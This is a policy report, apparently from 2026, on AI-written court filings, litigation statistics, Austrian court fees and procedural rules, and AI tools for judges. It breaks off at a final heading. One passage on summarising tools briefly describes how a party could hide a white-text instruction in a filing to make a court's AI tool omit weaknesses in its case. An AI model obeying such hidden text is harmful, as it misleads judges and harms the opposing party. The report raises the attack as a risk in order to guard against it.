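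To separate AI from other causes, Zhang and colleagues used prisoners as a comparison group, because they sue in the same courts but usually cannot use chatbots freely. For each district, they calculated the change in the share of non-prisoners without a lawyer and subtracted the change among prisoners. This removes the effect of any new court practice that affects both groups equally. By 2025 the remaining difference was 6.6 percentage points, or 5.7 after an adjustment for earlier trends.

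Prisoners are an imperfect comparison group. About nine in ten already sued without a lawyer, so that share had little room to rise. It fell slightly, which accounts for some of the 6.6 points. The three researchers work for micro1, a company that makes tests of legal AI, but the court data do not depend on those tests.

Law firms report even faster growth in narrower fields. The law firm Fisher Phillips counted 49 percent more employment lawsuits by people without a lawyer in 2025 than in 2024, according to *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026). The firm earns its money defending employers against such suits, so the court records are better evidence.

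### How much of the text AI wrote

Two of the studies also looked for AI-generated text in complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. Shah and Levy drew 200 complaints at random from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. They counted every complaint in which Pangram found any sign of AI. It flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, so false alarms can hardly explain the later rise.

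| Year | Cases with a self-represented party | Complaints flagged as containing AI text |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 11.6% | close to 0% |
| 2023 | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 16.8% | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | | 18.0% |

The sample has only 200 complaints a year, so the figure for early 2026 could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 24 percent. It also includes complaints by lawyers and has too few from people without a lawyer, because lawyers, journalists and researchers supply most of the archive it comes from. If self-represented parties use AI more than lawyers do, the true share is higher.

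Cohen-Sasson examined 12,842 complaints filed by people without a lawyer, in civil rights cases and a mixed group of cases under other federal laws. The study did not use a commercial detector. It ranked each complaint on three features typical of AI-generated text: sentences of similar length, frequent use of certain words and a varied vocabulary. Complaints with a high combined score were flagged. Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT was released, so the study subtracted the share of complaints flagged in that period from the share flagged afterwards.

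After this correction, 13.9 percent of freely written complaints since ChatGPT's release looked AI-written, compared with 4.3 percent of those on the courts' standard forms, which leave less room for free text. The method misses people who rewrite the chatbot's draft or only ask it for ideas. It could also count people who have picked up the style of AI-generated text.

Both results show a marked increase, but they are not directly comparable, since one gives a figure for each year and also covers lawyers, while the other is an average over almost three years. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* concludes that AI is difficult to pinpoint as the specific cause of the additional lawsuits, but that several signs point to it. That seems fair, since everyone gained access to chatbots at about the same time and researchers therefore cannot compare similar people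 with and without them.

### Whether US judges have more work

Shah and Levy measured activity by counting entries on the docket, the court's list of everything that happens in a case, such as motions, replies, orders and hearing dates. They counted entries from the first 180 days of each case, in 54 districts with complete records.

By the second quarter of 2025, cases with a self-represented party produced 158 percent more entries per court than before ChatGPT's release. There were more such cases, and the average number of entries per case had also risen, from 16.9 to 23.3. In cases where both sides had lawyers, the average rose from 18.2 to 22.5. The researchers suggest that lawyers are also using AI to write more, which would support Kanduth's remark that some of the long filings in Austria come from lawyers.

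The number of entries doesn't measure the length of documents, because a one-line scheduling order counts the same as a 400-page motion. US judges also complain about length, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2026), but that is testimony, like Kanduth's. The US data support the claim that courts receive more documents but don't show whether those documents are longer.

The additional activity has not slowed the courts so far. Cases without a lawyer were as likely to end within 180 days as before the pandemic. Judges may still be working harder, as a court's speed and workload can rise together. Austria's civil courts, for example, became faster while their calculated workload rose. Another possible explanation is that many of the new cases are easy to dispose of.

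Cohen-Sasson found some support for the second explanation. Courts dismissed 61.1 percent of the freely written complaints that looked AI-written, compared with 53.6 percent of the others. Almost half of the AI-flagged cases ended before the defendant had answered. Yet these complaints contained more legal citations to check, typically 6.0 per 1,000 words versus 4.4. The comparison covers only cases that have already ended, so it overrepresents quick dismissals.

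Shah and Levy found less change in the overall quality of cases. Among cases without a lawyer that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 63 percent after ChatGPT's release, up from 60 percent before. Plaintiffs and defendants without a lawyer had clear wins in fewer than 1 percent of cases in both periods.

In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79 percent of the complaints flagged for AI use came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70 percent of the other complaints. Measures aimed only at people who sue repeatedly would therefore miss most AI-written filings, at least in these US courts.

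### Other explanations for rising caseloads

US evidence suggests that economic hardship is not the reason more people are suing without a lawyer. Earlier research cited by Shah and Levy found that the share of self-represented parties stayed at about 11 percent even during the recession after 2008. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs who obtained a fee waiver because of low income fell from 42 to 36 percent after ChatGPT's release. In Britain, the economy is a more plausible cause, because people who lose their jobs are the most likely to go to an employment tribunal.

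A single mass claim can also distort the statistics. In fiscal year 2020, one federal district in Florida received about 196,000 complaints from people without a lawyer, mostly over allegedly defective earplugs. According to Zhang and colleagues, these made up 90 percent of all complaints filed nationwide by people who had no lawyer and were not in prison. The US studies exclude this episode. German and British reports of a wave of claims rarely explain whether they exclude similar mass claims.

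Easier electronic filing is harder to rule out as a cause of the increase. Comparing prisoners with other litigants does not help much, because online filing, like AI, mainly benefits people outside prison. But self-represented filings in 2025 exceeded their pre-ChatGPT peak in all but six US states, and local changes to filing systems are unlikely to have caused such a widespread increase.

New laws can change caseloads too. British employees gain stronger protection against dismissal in January 2027, which will probably bring more claims. This will make it hard to tell how much of any change in caseloads between 2026 and 2027 is due to AI.

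The German government proposed raising the limit for civil claims in the local courts from €5,000 to €10,000. Kremer (2025) commented on the bill for the judges' federation in *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Richterbundes zur öffentlichen Anhörung*. A higher limit moves cases from the regional courts to the local ones, where parties usually need no lawyer. Local judges may then see more self-represented parties even if nobody uses AI.

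Germany's criminal cases show how a backlog can grow without a wave of new cases. Osna.fm's *Over 1 Million Open Criminal Cases, 50,000 Suspects Released* reports that the number of open cases at prosecutors' offices rose from about 700,000 in 2020 to more than one million at the end of 2025. Prosecutors received about 5.5 million new cases in 2025, as in each of the two previous years. The backlog grew by an average of about 60,000 cases a year, or about 1 percent of the new cases. A slight staff shortage or slightly more complicated cases would be enough to leave that many cases unfinished each year.

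The steady number of new cases in Germany also casts some doubt on the Austrian prosecutors' claim that they face a flood of criminal complaints. If chatbots led large numbers of people to report offences, the German figure should have risen by 2025. This evidence is not conclusive, because Germany legalised the possession of small amounts of cannabis in 2024, and the resulting drop in cannabis cases could hide an increase in other cases. The increase may also have begun only in 2026.

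### What carries over to Austria

People can sue without a lawyer in almost any civil case in a US federal court, but in Austria they can do so mainly in small claims and in tenancy, family, labour and social security disputes. The US findings apply mainly to these Austrian cases, and much of the German and British testimony comes from the same areas. An increase in AI-written filings is therefore plausible at Austria's district courts and its labour and social courts, but much less plausible in large commercial disputes, where only lawyers can file.

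Austrian claimants must use a standard form for money claims up to €75,000, which probably limits the effect as well. The US study found far fewer signs of AI on standard forms than in freely written complaints. But an Austrian claimant can still send long submissions after the opponent objects to the payment order.

Suing is also priced differently in the US and Austria. A million-dollar suit in a US federal court costs the same $405 to file as a small claim, and the loser normally does not pay the winner's lawyer. In Austria, the fee rises with the amount claimed, and the loser normally pays the winner's lawyer. This should deter some people who know about it, but the man in Salzburg did not know.

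A weak claim may take up more of a judge's time in Austria than in the United States. US courts end many cases flagged as AI-written before the defendant has answered. An Austrian district court normally holds a hearing, and the judge has to prepare for it even if the claim is unlikely to succeed.

The timing of the US increase suggests that AI did not cause most of Austria's judge shortage. The load at Austrian district courts rose from 102 percent in 2021 to 112 percent in 2023. In 2023 only 1 percent of the US complaints showed signs of AI, and the share of self-represented parties had not yet risen. Unless Austrians began using chatbots for lawsuits much earlier than Americans, something other than AI must have caused that rise. AI could have contributed after 2023, when the load rose further, reaching 120 percent by 2025.

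In 2025, US federal courts received 18,280 more cases with a self-represented party than the average before ChatGPT, equal to about 8.4 percent of all their earlier civil cases. As a rough estimate, the same growth in Austria would add about 6,200 cases a year to the 2022 level of 73,000 contested civil and commercial cases. At the ministry's average of 280 minutes for an ordinary district court dispute, the added cases would occupy about 17 judges, or 7 percent of the 250 that the associations said in October were missing. The number would be lower if the lawyer requirement and higher costs keep people from suing, and higher if AI also makes each case longer.

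## Whether to restrict AI-written filings

Extra cases that would occupy about 17 judges cannot explain the Austrian shortage, but they would give courts a reason to look for ways to limit the number and length of filings. In October and November 2026 the Austrian associations asked for more posts, not limits on filings. Some German judges and lawyers want new rules against abusive filings. Such rules can also stop people who have a valid claim but cannot afford a lawyer, so each proposal has to be judged partly by whom it would shut out.

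### The case for letting people use AI

Kurier's *Gerichtskosten steigen erneut* (2026) reports that fixed court fees in Austria rose by 23 percent in April 2025 and by another 5.7 percent on 1 August 2026, a total of 30 percent. The two increases raised the fee for an uncontested divorce from €312 to €406. Filing a claim for €4,000 cost €412 in June, according to an example in the notes on the budget act published by Parlament, and would cost about €435 now. Armenak Utudjian, president of the national bar (Österreichischer Rechtsanwaltskammertag, ÖRAK), said that large parts of the population find it ever harder to afford to enforce their rights.

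A claimant who hires a lawyer also pays the lawyer's fees and gets the money back only after winning. In a dispute over a rental deposit of €1,500, the costs may exceed the deposit. Legal aid covers only people who could not meet their basic living needs if they paid these costs, which excludes many people on ordinary incomes. Without a chatbot, they would probably write the claim alone or give up.

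The American sociologist Rebecca Sandefur argued in *Access to What?* (2019), before chatbots could draft a claim, that people can often resolve legal problems lawfully without a lawyer. In her view, access to justice means access to a fair resolution, and hiring a lawyer is only one way to get it. Using a chatbot that puts the facts in order and names the right section of the statute could be another.

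The German judges' group Neue Richter*innenvereinigung (NRV) wants new limits but, according to Reeßing, acknowledges that AI can help people state their case effectively despite language barriers, little legal knowledge and no experience dealing with authorities. This may also help Austrian judges, who must guide self-represented parties through the procedure, because a party with a clear claim needs less guidance.

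The evidence on how people without a lawyer fare in court comes mainly from the United States. Clear wins for them were very rare both before and after ChatGPT's release, so AI has not made them noticeably more successful on average.

But many more of them now have their claims heard. The number of cases with a self-represented plaintiff roughly doubled to 39,167 in 2025, while the dismissal rate rose only from 60 to 63 percent. If those rates applied to all of these cases, the number that courts did not dismiss would have risen from about 7,900 to 14,500 a year. Some of these plaintiffs will have settled, which does not count as a clear win. Others will have lost later, after more work for everyone.

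### Warnings about wrong advice

Austrian advisers see the cases in which a chatbot was wrong. MeinBezirk's *ChatGPT statt Anwalt* (2026) collects warnings from lawyers, consumer advisers and the Vienna Chamber of Labour, which represents employees. Reinhold Schranz, head of the European Consumer Centre in Austria, said more and more people write complaints and demand letters with ChatGPT and similar tools, mostly about tenancy, travel, warranties and damages. The chatbot also supplies a legal assessment, which people assume is correct because it is well written.

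Jasmin Haindl of the Chamber of Labour described an employee who wanted to leave his job quickly. A chatbot advised him to resign with immediate effect, which Austrian law allows only for a serious reason. The hotel employee in Salzburg who lost €4,000 had made the same mistake.

The advisers also report that chatbots often apply German law. The mistake is easy to make because Germany produces far more legal text in the same language. An Austrian judge applies Austrian law whatever the parties cite, so a tenant who relies on the German civil code can still win. The greater danger is that the chatbot asks about facts that matter in Germany and leaves out a fact that decides the case in Austria.

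The Viennese lawyer Stefan Heninger said chatbots' answers become less reliable as questions get vaguer and matters more complex. Utudjian compared the practice to looking up symptoms with "Dr. Google". Lawyers lose business to chatbots, which may bias them. The Chamber of Labour has less to gain from such a warning because it advises its members for free, but it mostly hears from people for whom something went wrong. None of these advisers gave an error rate.

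Their warnings support free advice more than limits on filings. Employees can already get advice from the Chamber of Labour, which also represents many of them in court. JustizOnline, the courts' website, could refer people to such services and show them the court fee before they submit a claim. That would have helped the man in Salzburg who did not expect to owe several thousand euros.

### What the right to a fair hearing allows

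Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects access to a court and the right to be heard there, but neither right is unlimited. In *Ashingdane v. the United Kingdom* (1985), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state may restrict access if it pursues a legitimate aim, uses proportionate means and leaves the essence of the right intact. Keeping the courts working for everyone is a legitimate aim.

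Proportionality is harder to establish. In *Kreuz v. Poland* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because Polish courts had required a businessman to pay a fee about equal to an average annual salary. The fee might have been acceptable if it had been lower or if the courts had properly assessed what he could pay.

A rule against repetition or deliberate delay is therefore easier to defend than one that restricts everyone who uses AI. A rule is also easier to defend if the judge can make exceptions.

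### Rules that Austrian courts already have

Austrian law already has several rules against abusive, confused or late filings. They apply whether a person or a language model wrote the text.

| Procedure | Rule | What triggers it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | § 86a Code of Civil Procedure | A filing so confused that its request is unclear, or one that only repeats earlier points | The judge rejects it and can put further filings of this kind in the file without a decision |
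| Civil | § 179 Code of Civil Procedure | Facts or evidence that a party held back through gross negligence and that would cause considerable delay | The judge disregards them |
| Civil | § 408 Code of Civil Procedure | Obviously vexatious litigation | The loser compensates the winner, if the winner asks for it |
| Administrative | § 34 General Administrative Procedure Act (AVG) | Disruptive behaviour or insulting filings | Disciplinary fine of up to €726 |
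| Administrative | § 35 AVG | Obviously vexatious use of an authority or court | Penalty of up to €726 |
| Criminal | § 297 Criminal Code | Knowingly accusing an innocent person | Prison sentence |

Civil judges can also refuse legal aid for a case that is obviously vexatious or hopeless, though the applicant may be able to continue without it.

Most of these rules require bad faith or gross carelessness. A tenant who trusts a chatbot and sends the court 200 orderly pages has shown neither. § 86a does not require bad faith, but it covers only confused or repetitive text.

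Criminal complaints are the hardest filings to limit. A fee or a lawyer requirement would deter victims of violence and fraud as well as people with a grudge, and the state has an interest in learning about offences. The threat of prison does not deter someone who honestly believes a chatbot's claim that a neighbour has committed six offences. A form that asks for the facts behind each accusation would be a milder way to reduce the amount of reading.

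### The first penalty for AI-written filings

On 1 September 2026 the Federal Administrative Court used § 35 AVG against AI-written filings for the first time. It penalised a person who had sent it twelve statements in under four months during a dispute with the data protection authority.

The BVwG gave these reasons for the penalty of €200:

- The statements only repeated the points of the original challenge and contained no new facts or evidence.
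- They made no sense to the court and did not explain what the dispute was about.
- The sender had not labelled them as AI-written, although the court considered this a duty under EU law.
- The sender kept submitting long and improper texts without any reason to do so.

Under the court's definition, people act vexatiously if they turn to an authority or court knowing that their submission is groundless, hopeless, useless and pointless, or if they only want to bother the authority. The court added that judges usually impose this penalty only with extreme caution and in exceptional cases.

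The court did not allow an ordinary appeal to the Supreme Administrative Court. The sender could still apply to that court directly, but would need a lawyer and would have to raise an important legal question. The case against the data protection authority continued, so the penalty did not prevent the sender from getting a decision on the challenge itself. The penalty is therefore easy to reconcile with Article 6.

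The BVwG has long been able to impose such penalties. In an earlier case that also involved data protection law, it imposed a penalty of €150 for vexatious conduct. In another, it dismissed a complaint by someone whom an authority had penalised over requests under the new freedom of information act. The court can also impose larger fines, such as the €500 disciplinary fine it imposed under § 34 in a case from Tyrol.

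A €200 penalty is small compared with the work of reading the filings. At Kanduth's figure of €140,000 a year for a judge's post and 1,680 working hours, it pays for about 2.4 hours of a judge's time. At two minutes a page, a judge can read 72 pages in that time, and the twelve statements had several hundred pages.

Courts elsewhere charge more. Schebitz (2026) reports in *KI-Schriftsatz* that Bavaria's constitutional court imposed its maximum fee of €3,000 for an AI-written filing that cited invented rulings. A fee that high would deter more people, but it could also ruin someone on a low income who did not know that chatbots invent rulings.

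Penalties also come too late to stop most long filings. The judge first has to read enough of them to establish that they are vexatious, and the definition of "vexatious" excludes people who believe in their case. A penalty for persistent repetition misses first-time filers, who submitted most of the AI-flagged complaints in the US data.

### Advance payments in family cases

The NRV wants to stop repetition earlier, by making people pay before the court acts. Its section for family law published the proposal on 29 September 2026, as an addition to a planned German reform of the law on parents and children. Reeßing gives the text of the changes, which would work as follows:

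- **Repeated applications:** In some family disputes, German courts send an application to the other side only after the applicant has paid the fee. The NRV wants to extend this rule to applications that merely repeat earlier ones the court has already handled properly.
- **Evidence:** In many cases about children, the court itself decides which evidence it needs. A parent who insists on a different form of evidence, such as another witness, might have to pay for it in advance.
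- **Changes to earlier decisions:** The NRV would prefer to leave the present rule on changing custody and contact decisions as it is. If parliament does amend the rule, the group wants a waiting period of six months after a decision becomes final.

The NRV says that a growing number of people want to disrupt the courts and do not expect a useful decision from them. They file one complaint after another about delay or not being heard, and challenge the judge for bias. Often they then challenge the judges who have to decide on the first challenge. Hearings already scheduled cannot take place. Language models let the same people produce large amounts of text that the court must read.

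Advance payments would suit repeated applications well, because the applicant has already had a hearing. The NRV cites a July 2026 decision by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court to show that rules against abuse are permissible in principle. But someone would still have to compare the new application with the old one, and a chatbot can easily add a detail that makes the new one look different. The payments would probably do little against serial challenges for bias, which the NRV describes as a large part of the problem.

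The waiting period is riskier because the proposed wording makes no exception for a parent who learns of a new danger to a child two months after the decision. Courts could probably still act on their own initiative to protect the child, but a parent who wants more contact because the other parent has moved would have to wait.

Any payment also needs an exemption for people who cannot afford it, and deciding who qualifies takes work. According to Parlament, lawmakers abolished the court fee for interim injunctions against violence in 2013 because people seeking protection often applied for legal aid and got it. The fee had created extra applications for judges to decide. The June 2026 draft of the budget act brought the fee back, but charged it to the violent person, and only if the court issues the injunction.

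### The fee for registering an appeal

The same draft contained another fee, unrelated to AI, which newspapers and lawyers described as a charge for written judgments. It came out of the task review and was meant to save judges the time they spend writing judgments that nobody challenges. It shows how a fee can reduce the courts' work and whom it affects.

Judges can announce a civil judgment orally at the end of the hearing. A shortened written judgment is then enough unless a party registers an appeal, at once or within 14 days of receiving the transcript. If one does, the judge has to write out the full reasons, and the party then has four weeks to file the appeal. According to the notes on the draft, many parties register an appeal and never file it.

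Under the draft, these parties would owe a quarter of the normal appeal fee once the four weeks have passed. A party who does appeal would still pay the full fee. Appeal fees depend on the sum in dispute. In a case recorded by the legal database JUSLINE, the authorities charged €6,898 for an appeal. At the draft's rate, registering that appeal and then dropping it would have cost about €1,700.

Wassermann (2026), in *Nächster Justiz-Hammer*, quotes Bernhard Fink, president of the bar in Carinthia, who said that the plan massively endangered access to justice. The national bar set out its objections in detail in ÖRAK's *Budgetbegleitgesetz 2027-2028*, its opinion of 21 June:

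- The fee for the first instance already covers the written judgment.
- The appeal court does no work on an appeal that nobody files, so there is no reason to charge an appeal fee.
- The loser needs the full reasons to judge whether an appeal could succeed, especially if it would concern how the judge assessed the evidence.
- The parties do not control whether the judge announces the judgment orally or reserves it for writing. In the second case, they get the full text without an extra fee.
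- The government offers no figures on how many appeals parties register and then drop.

The third objection is the most convincing. A losing party who reads a well-reasoned judgment and decides not to appeal has acted sensibly and saved the appeal court a case. The fee would penalise that decision and make appealing relatively cheaper, because the party would lose a quarter of the appeal fee either way.

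However, the bar exaggerates when it writes that parties would get the full judgment only after paying. According to the notes, the fee falls due after the appeal period has ended, when the party has had the judgment for four weeks, so the draft would charge for the reasons without withholding them. This matters under Article 6 because in *Hadjianastassiou v. Greece* (1992) the European Court of Human Rights required courts to give reasons clear enough for people to use their right to appeal.

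The union section for judges and prosecutors (GÖD-Bundesvertretung Richterinnen und Richter, Staatsanwältinnen und Staatsanwälte) wanted to go further. It asked for at least half of the appeal fee to be due as soon as a party registers the appeal, arguing that the judge's work on the full text starts then. This would come closer to what the bar fears, and the remaining half would do even less to deter a weak appeal.

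A constitutional challenge to the size of the fee would probably fail. According to JUSLINE, Austria's Constitutional Court gives lawmakers wide discretion and has upheld appeal fees that rise with the sum in dispute and have no upper limit. The bar's objection about unequal treatment is more likely to succeed because it does not depend on the fee's size.

Parliament passed the budget act on 8 July 2026. Parliament's press service lists no late changes to court fees, so the new fee has probably become law unless the budget committee had already removed it.

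The act also restricts appeals in small cases by raising the limit below which they are allowed only on narrow grounds. According to the committee's text, published by Parlament, the limit will rise from €2,700 to €3,500 for decisions from 1 January 2027. Below it, the loser can challenge the judge's reading of the law and the most serious procedural errors, but not the findings of fact. ÖRAK objects that a court could then refuse relevant evidence without consequences. The union section asked for a limit of at least €5,000. That would cover most of the cases where the sum in dispute is low enough for people to sue without a lawyer, so many self-represented parties would have only one chance to prove their facts.

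### Pressing parties to present everything early

Justice minister Sporrer's planned reform of civil procedure would affect the timing of filings. In her reaction to the protest, which trend published on 12 October, she said parties should present their arguments and evidence earlier to shorten cases and avoid unnecessary delays. She did not say what would happen to a party who presents them late.

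Judges can already disregard late facts under § 179, but only if the party was grossly negligent and the delay would be considerable. A stricter rule could drop one of these conditions or set a fixed deadline. It would help against people who send a new statement every ten days or so, as happened in the Federal Administrative Court case, although the civil reform would not apply to that court.

It could also make the first filing longer. A lawyer who is not allowed to add anything later will include every argument that might become relevant, and a language model can supply dozens in minutes. The judge would then receive one 150-page filing instead of three 30-page filings.

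People without a lawyer would have the most trouble with an early deadline. They often learn which facts matter only when the judge discusses the case with them at the first hearing. A deadline before that hearing could, for example, exclude the one document that proves a tenant's claim. A deadline a few weeks after the hearing would be fairer and easier to reconcile with the right to be heard, because the judge would already have told both sides what was still missing.

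### Page limits and structured forms

A page limit is the most direct answer to Kanduth's complaint. At two minutes a page, a 20-page limit would cut the reading time for a 400-page filing from more than 13 hours to 40 minutes. The European Court of Human Rights itself requires applicants to fill in a form and lets them add at most 20 pages of explanation, so it would be hard to argue that Article 6 forbids page limits altogether.

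The comparison is imperfect because that court deals with cases after national judges have established the facts, while a district court has to establish them itself. A tenant who complains of 15 defects over six years may need more than 20 pages, so the judge should be able to allow more. The limit would also have to treat attachments separately, since a party can't shorten a contract or a medical report.

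Austrian lawmakers could start with a weaker rule. If a filing exceeded the limit, the court would ask for a summary of, say, ten pages by a set deadline. Only someone who ignored the request would risk having their filing rejected. According to the judge, ten pages would have been enough for the 200-page claims in Salzburg.

A good argument against page limits used to be that people without training found it hard to shorten a text. Language models have weakened this argument because they can condense 200 pages as quickly as they produce them. A page limit would still put people who write by hand or do not use computers at a disadvantage, but they rarely send 200 pages.

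Forms determine what people write about as well as how much. Besides the existing form for money claims, JustizOnline could offer forms for common tenancy disputes, with separate fields for each defect, its date and the evidence. Each form would also need a field for anything else, because a badly designed form can leave no room for an unusual claim.

### Compulsory lawyers

Parliament could also require a lawyer in more cases, by lowering the €5,000 limit or by ending the exceptions for tenancy and labour disputes. A lawyer filters out hopeless claims and is liable to the client for mistakes. This change would probably reduce AI-written filings more than any of the other measures.

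It would also shut out the most people. Someone with a claim for €2,000 might have to pay a lawyer a large part of that amount before knowing whether the claim will succeed. In *Airey v. Ireland* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because a woman could not afford a lawyer for a complicated separation case and the state offered no legal aid. Austria would therefore have to pay for more lawyers through legal aid, and judges would have to decide more applications for it.

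The rule could be milder in labour and social security cases, where officials of the Chamber of Labour and the unions can also represent people. Tenants and separated parents have no comparable service that covers all of them.

Lawyers are not a reliable filter either. The appeals that reached the Austrian Supreme Court in 2025 with invented rulings in them came from lawyers. Requiring a lawyer would mainly reduce the number of claims, including valid ones, and would do less to shorten the rest.

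### Disclosure of AI use

The Federal Administrative Court faulted the sender for not labeling the twelve statements as AI-generated. It cited an EU-wide duty to label such content, probably the one in Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2026.

That provision is a weak basis for a duty towards courts. It requires AI users to label text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, and a statement to a court does not normally do that. The act also exempts personal, non-professional use. If the four months ended shortly before the decision, much of the material must have arrived before August. The penalty does not depend on a duty to label, because pointless repetition is vexatious with or without a label.

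Austria could create its own duty to disclose AI use by adding a question to JustizOnline and the paper forms. This would exclude nobody and cost almost nothing. But dishonest users would deny using AI, and honest ones might worry that the judge would take their claim less seriously. The judge would also learn little about the text's quality from the disclosure, since a careful person who used AI for grammar and a careless one who used it for everything would both have to disclose it.

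A declaration about citations would be more useful. It could require anyone who cites a court ruling to confirm that they have looked it up and to attach a link or a copy. People without a lawyer could comply because the official legal database is free. Filers would discover any rulings a chatbot had invented before the filing reached the judge. If they could not find a ruling, they could leave it out without harming their case, because the judge has to know the law anyway.

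## Whether AI tools for courts would relieve them

AI tools could help judges get through the filings they receive, while limits on filings would reduce what reaches them. The relief Sporrer promised in October included AI tools that the justice system is developing itself, according to trend, but she gave no date for them or estimate of the hours they would save. In a September interview carried by News.at, Kanduth told the news agency APA that the ministry had promised judges such tools but had so far not involved the judges.

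### What exists and what the ministry plans

Austrian courts have used AI for years, mostly for office work. In *e-Justice in Österreich*, ministry officials Gottwald and Schneider (2024) listed the existing tools and current projects, a list they presented at a German conference on court technology in September 2024. In an answer to parliament a year later, Sporrer (2025) described the courts' use of AI. The table compares the two accounts.

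| Task | September 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting documents and recognising details such as file numbers | In use | In use |
| Preparing the anonymisation of decisions | In use | In use |
| Speech recognition | In use | In use |
| Transcribing dictations and recordings of hearings | Pilot project | Not mentioned separately |
| Translating documents in case files | Project | Not mentioned |
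| Putting questions to a language model about the courts' own collection of decisions | Pilot project | Not mentioned |
| Summarising | Planned | Mentioned as a possible use |

Of these uses, summarising would help most with a 400-page filing, but it was the least advanced. Sporrer (2026) wrote in May that a working group on AI in the justice system, set up in 2024, was still drafting guidelines for lawful and ethical use. Staff seminars were due to start in the third quarter. In November, Summer still described the ministry's AI applications as planned, so most judges probably had no official summarising tool when they protested.

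The tools already in use mainly save time in the court offices. That could help the ministry justify turning clerks' posts into judges' posts, but it does little to help judges read long filings.

Transcription could help both groups. Austrian judges usually dictate the record during a hearing, and with an automatic transcript they could concentrate on the witness. But a full transcript of a four-hour hearing is much longer than a dictated record, and the judge may have to read it again before writing the judgment.

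Neither Sporrer nor the two officials gave error rates or time savings for any of these tools.

### The research tools judges want

The judges' association does not oppose AI. Summer pointed out that judges had helped test the digital case file. She wrote that the association had asked the ministry several times, most recently in the working group, for up-to-date AI research tools like those already on the market. Without them, she argued, judges would be at a structural disadvantage to better-equipped legal professions.

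A research tool searches statutes and rulings. It could quickly show a judge whether a cited ruling exists, whether it supports the claim and whether later rulings contradict it, but unlike a summarising tool, it would not condense a 400-page filing. Lawyers can already buy research tools, while the ministry still has to develop its own.

The ministry's technology policy may be one reason it has not met this request. Sporrer wrote in May that the ministry uses no cloud services from outside Europe, and the language models in the 2024 pilot were meant to run on the justice system's own computers. This protects confidential case files but rules out many commercial products. The policy makes more sense for summarising, which requires the whole file, than for research, because a judge can usually ask a legal question without naming anyone.

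Summer also argued that using AI to process AI-written filings would at first only address a burden that AI had added, and could not be expected to make up for the staff shortage.

### A 400-page filing with a summarising tool

Suppose a tenant sues a landlord for damages and files a 400-page claim. A language model can process a text of this length within minutes. A good tool could give the judge an overview containing:

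- the exact demands and the sums involved
- every alleged fact, with its date and page number
- the evidence offered for each fact
- all cited rulings
- passages that only repeat earlier ones

The judge would still have to read the demands in the original, because a civil court may not award anything the tenant did not ask for. The judge would also have to look up the important passages and rulings. With page numbers, the judge could quickly check the facts on the list, but finding out whether a fact is missing would take much longer.

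For example, the landlord might reply that the three-year limitation period has expired. A single sentence on page 212 of the claim mentions a letter from two years ago, before the period ended, in which the landlord accepted responsibility. Under Austrian law, such an acknowledgement restarts the period, so this sentence could decide the case. The tool may have left it out because it did not seem important before the landlord replied.

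After the reply, the judge could reduce this risk by searching the claim again for any acknowledgement by the landlord. An experienced judge would know to do this, but would not always know what to search for in a less common kind of case.

The next table estimates the time for the whole filing, again assuming two minutes a page for normal reading. With the tool, the judge spends ten seconds skimming each page and checks 40 passages at three minutes each. With or without the tool, the judge also checks 15 rulings at five minutes each. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

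| Step | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the overview | | 20 minutes |
| Reading or skimming the filing | 800 minutes | 67 minutes |
| Checking passages in the original | | 120 minutes |
| Checking rulings | 75 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Total | 14 hours 35 minutes | 4 hours 42 minutes |

The tool saves almost ten hours. But if the tenant had made the same case in 20 pages with five rulings, the judge would have needed only 65 minutes without any tool. The tool therefore removes about three quarters of the extra work but leaves more than three and a half hours of it, so Summer is right about filings like this one.

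### What happens if the tool misses the decisive point

If the judge overlooks the sentence on page 212, the tenant may lose the case and appeal, and the appeal court may send it back for another hearing. If this added 40 hours of work, a tool that saved ten hours per filing would still save time overall unless it led to such a mistake in about one case in four. No court could accept that many wrong judgments, so the ministry would need a separate standard for accuracy.

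Some mistakes would never come to light. A tenant without a lawyer may not realise that the judge missed something, and in small cases the grounds for appeal are narrow.

As a safeguard, the court could send both sides the tool's list of facts before the hearing and ask what is missing. The tenant should know the claim best, but may not have read all 400 pages if a chatbot wrote them.

Parties could also try to deceive the tool, for example by hiding an instruction in white text to leave out weaknesses in their case. In *Einsatz, Chancen und Risiken künstlicher Intelligenz in der Justiz* (2026), its answer to questions from members of parliament, the German federal government mentions possible manipulation among the risks of AI in court.

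### How much time the tools would have to save

Summer's argument is weaker for tools that judges can use in all their cases. A research tool also saves time when both parties have written short filings without AI, and those savings could outweigh the work that AI-written filings add.

The table below shows how much time a tool would have to save each of the 1,478 district and regional judges, on average, in a 42-week working year. The first two rows use the earlier assumption of 84,000 civil cases.

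| What the tool should make up for | Equivalent in judges | Time saved per judge each week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 extra pages in every civil case | 17 | 27 minutes |
| 30 extra pages in every civil case | 50 | 1 hour 21 minutes |
| The shortage of 250 judges | 250 | 6 hours 46 minutes |
| The shortage and 30 extra pages | 300 | 8 hours 7 minutes |

A good research tool might save 27 minutes a week on its own. If so, AI could save judges slightly more time than the additional reading takes. Nobody has counted the extra pages, so it is unknown which of the first two rows is closer to reality. The German government wrote in May that it had no reliable figures showing a recent increase in AI-written filings.

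To make up for the staff shortage, AI tools would have to save each judge almost seven hours a week, about a sixth of a normal working week. Faster research and sorting are unlikely to save that much, and the tools can do little to shorten hearings, where people have to tell the court what happened. They would also have to speed up the writing of judgments. Language models can draft the routine parts of a judgment, such as the summary of each side's claims, but the 2024 list of Austrian projects does not include this.

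Judges would probably use the first hours they saved to work less unpaid overtime. That would address one of the associations' main complaints, but people waiting for a judgment might not notice any difference.

### What German judges demand

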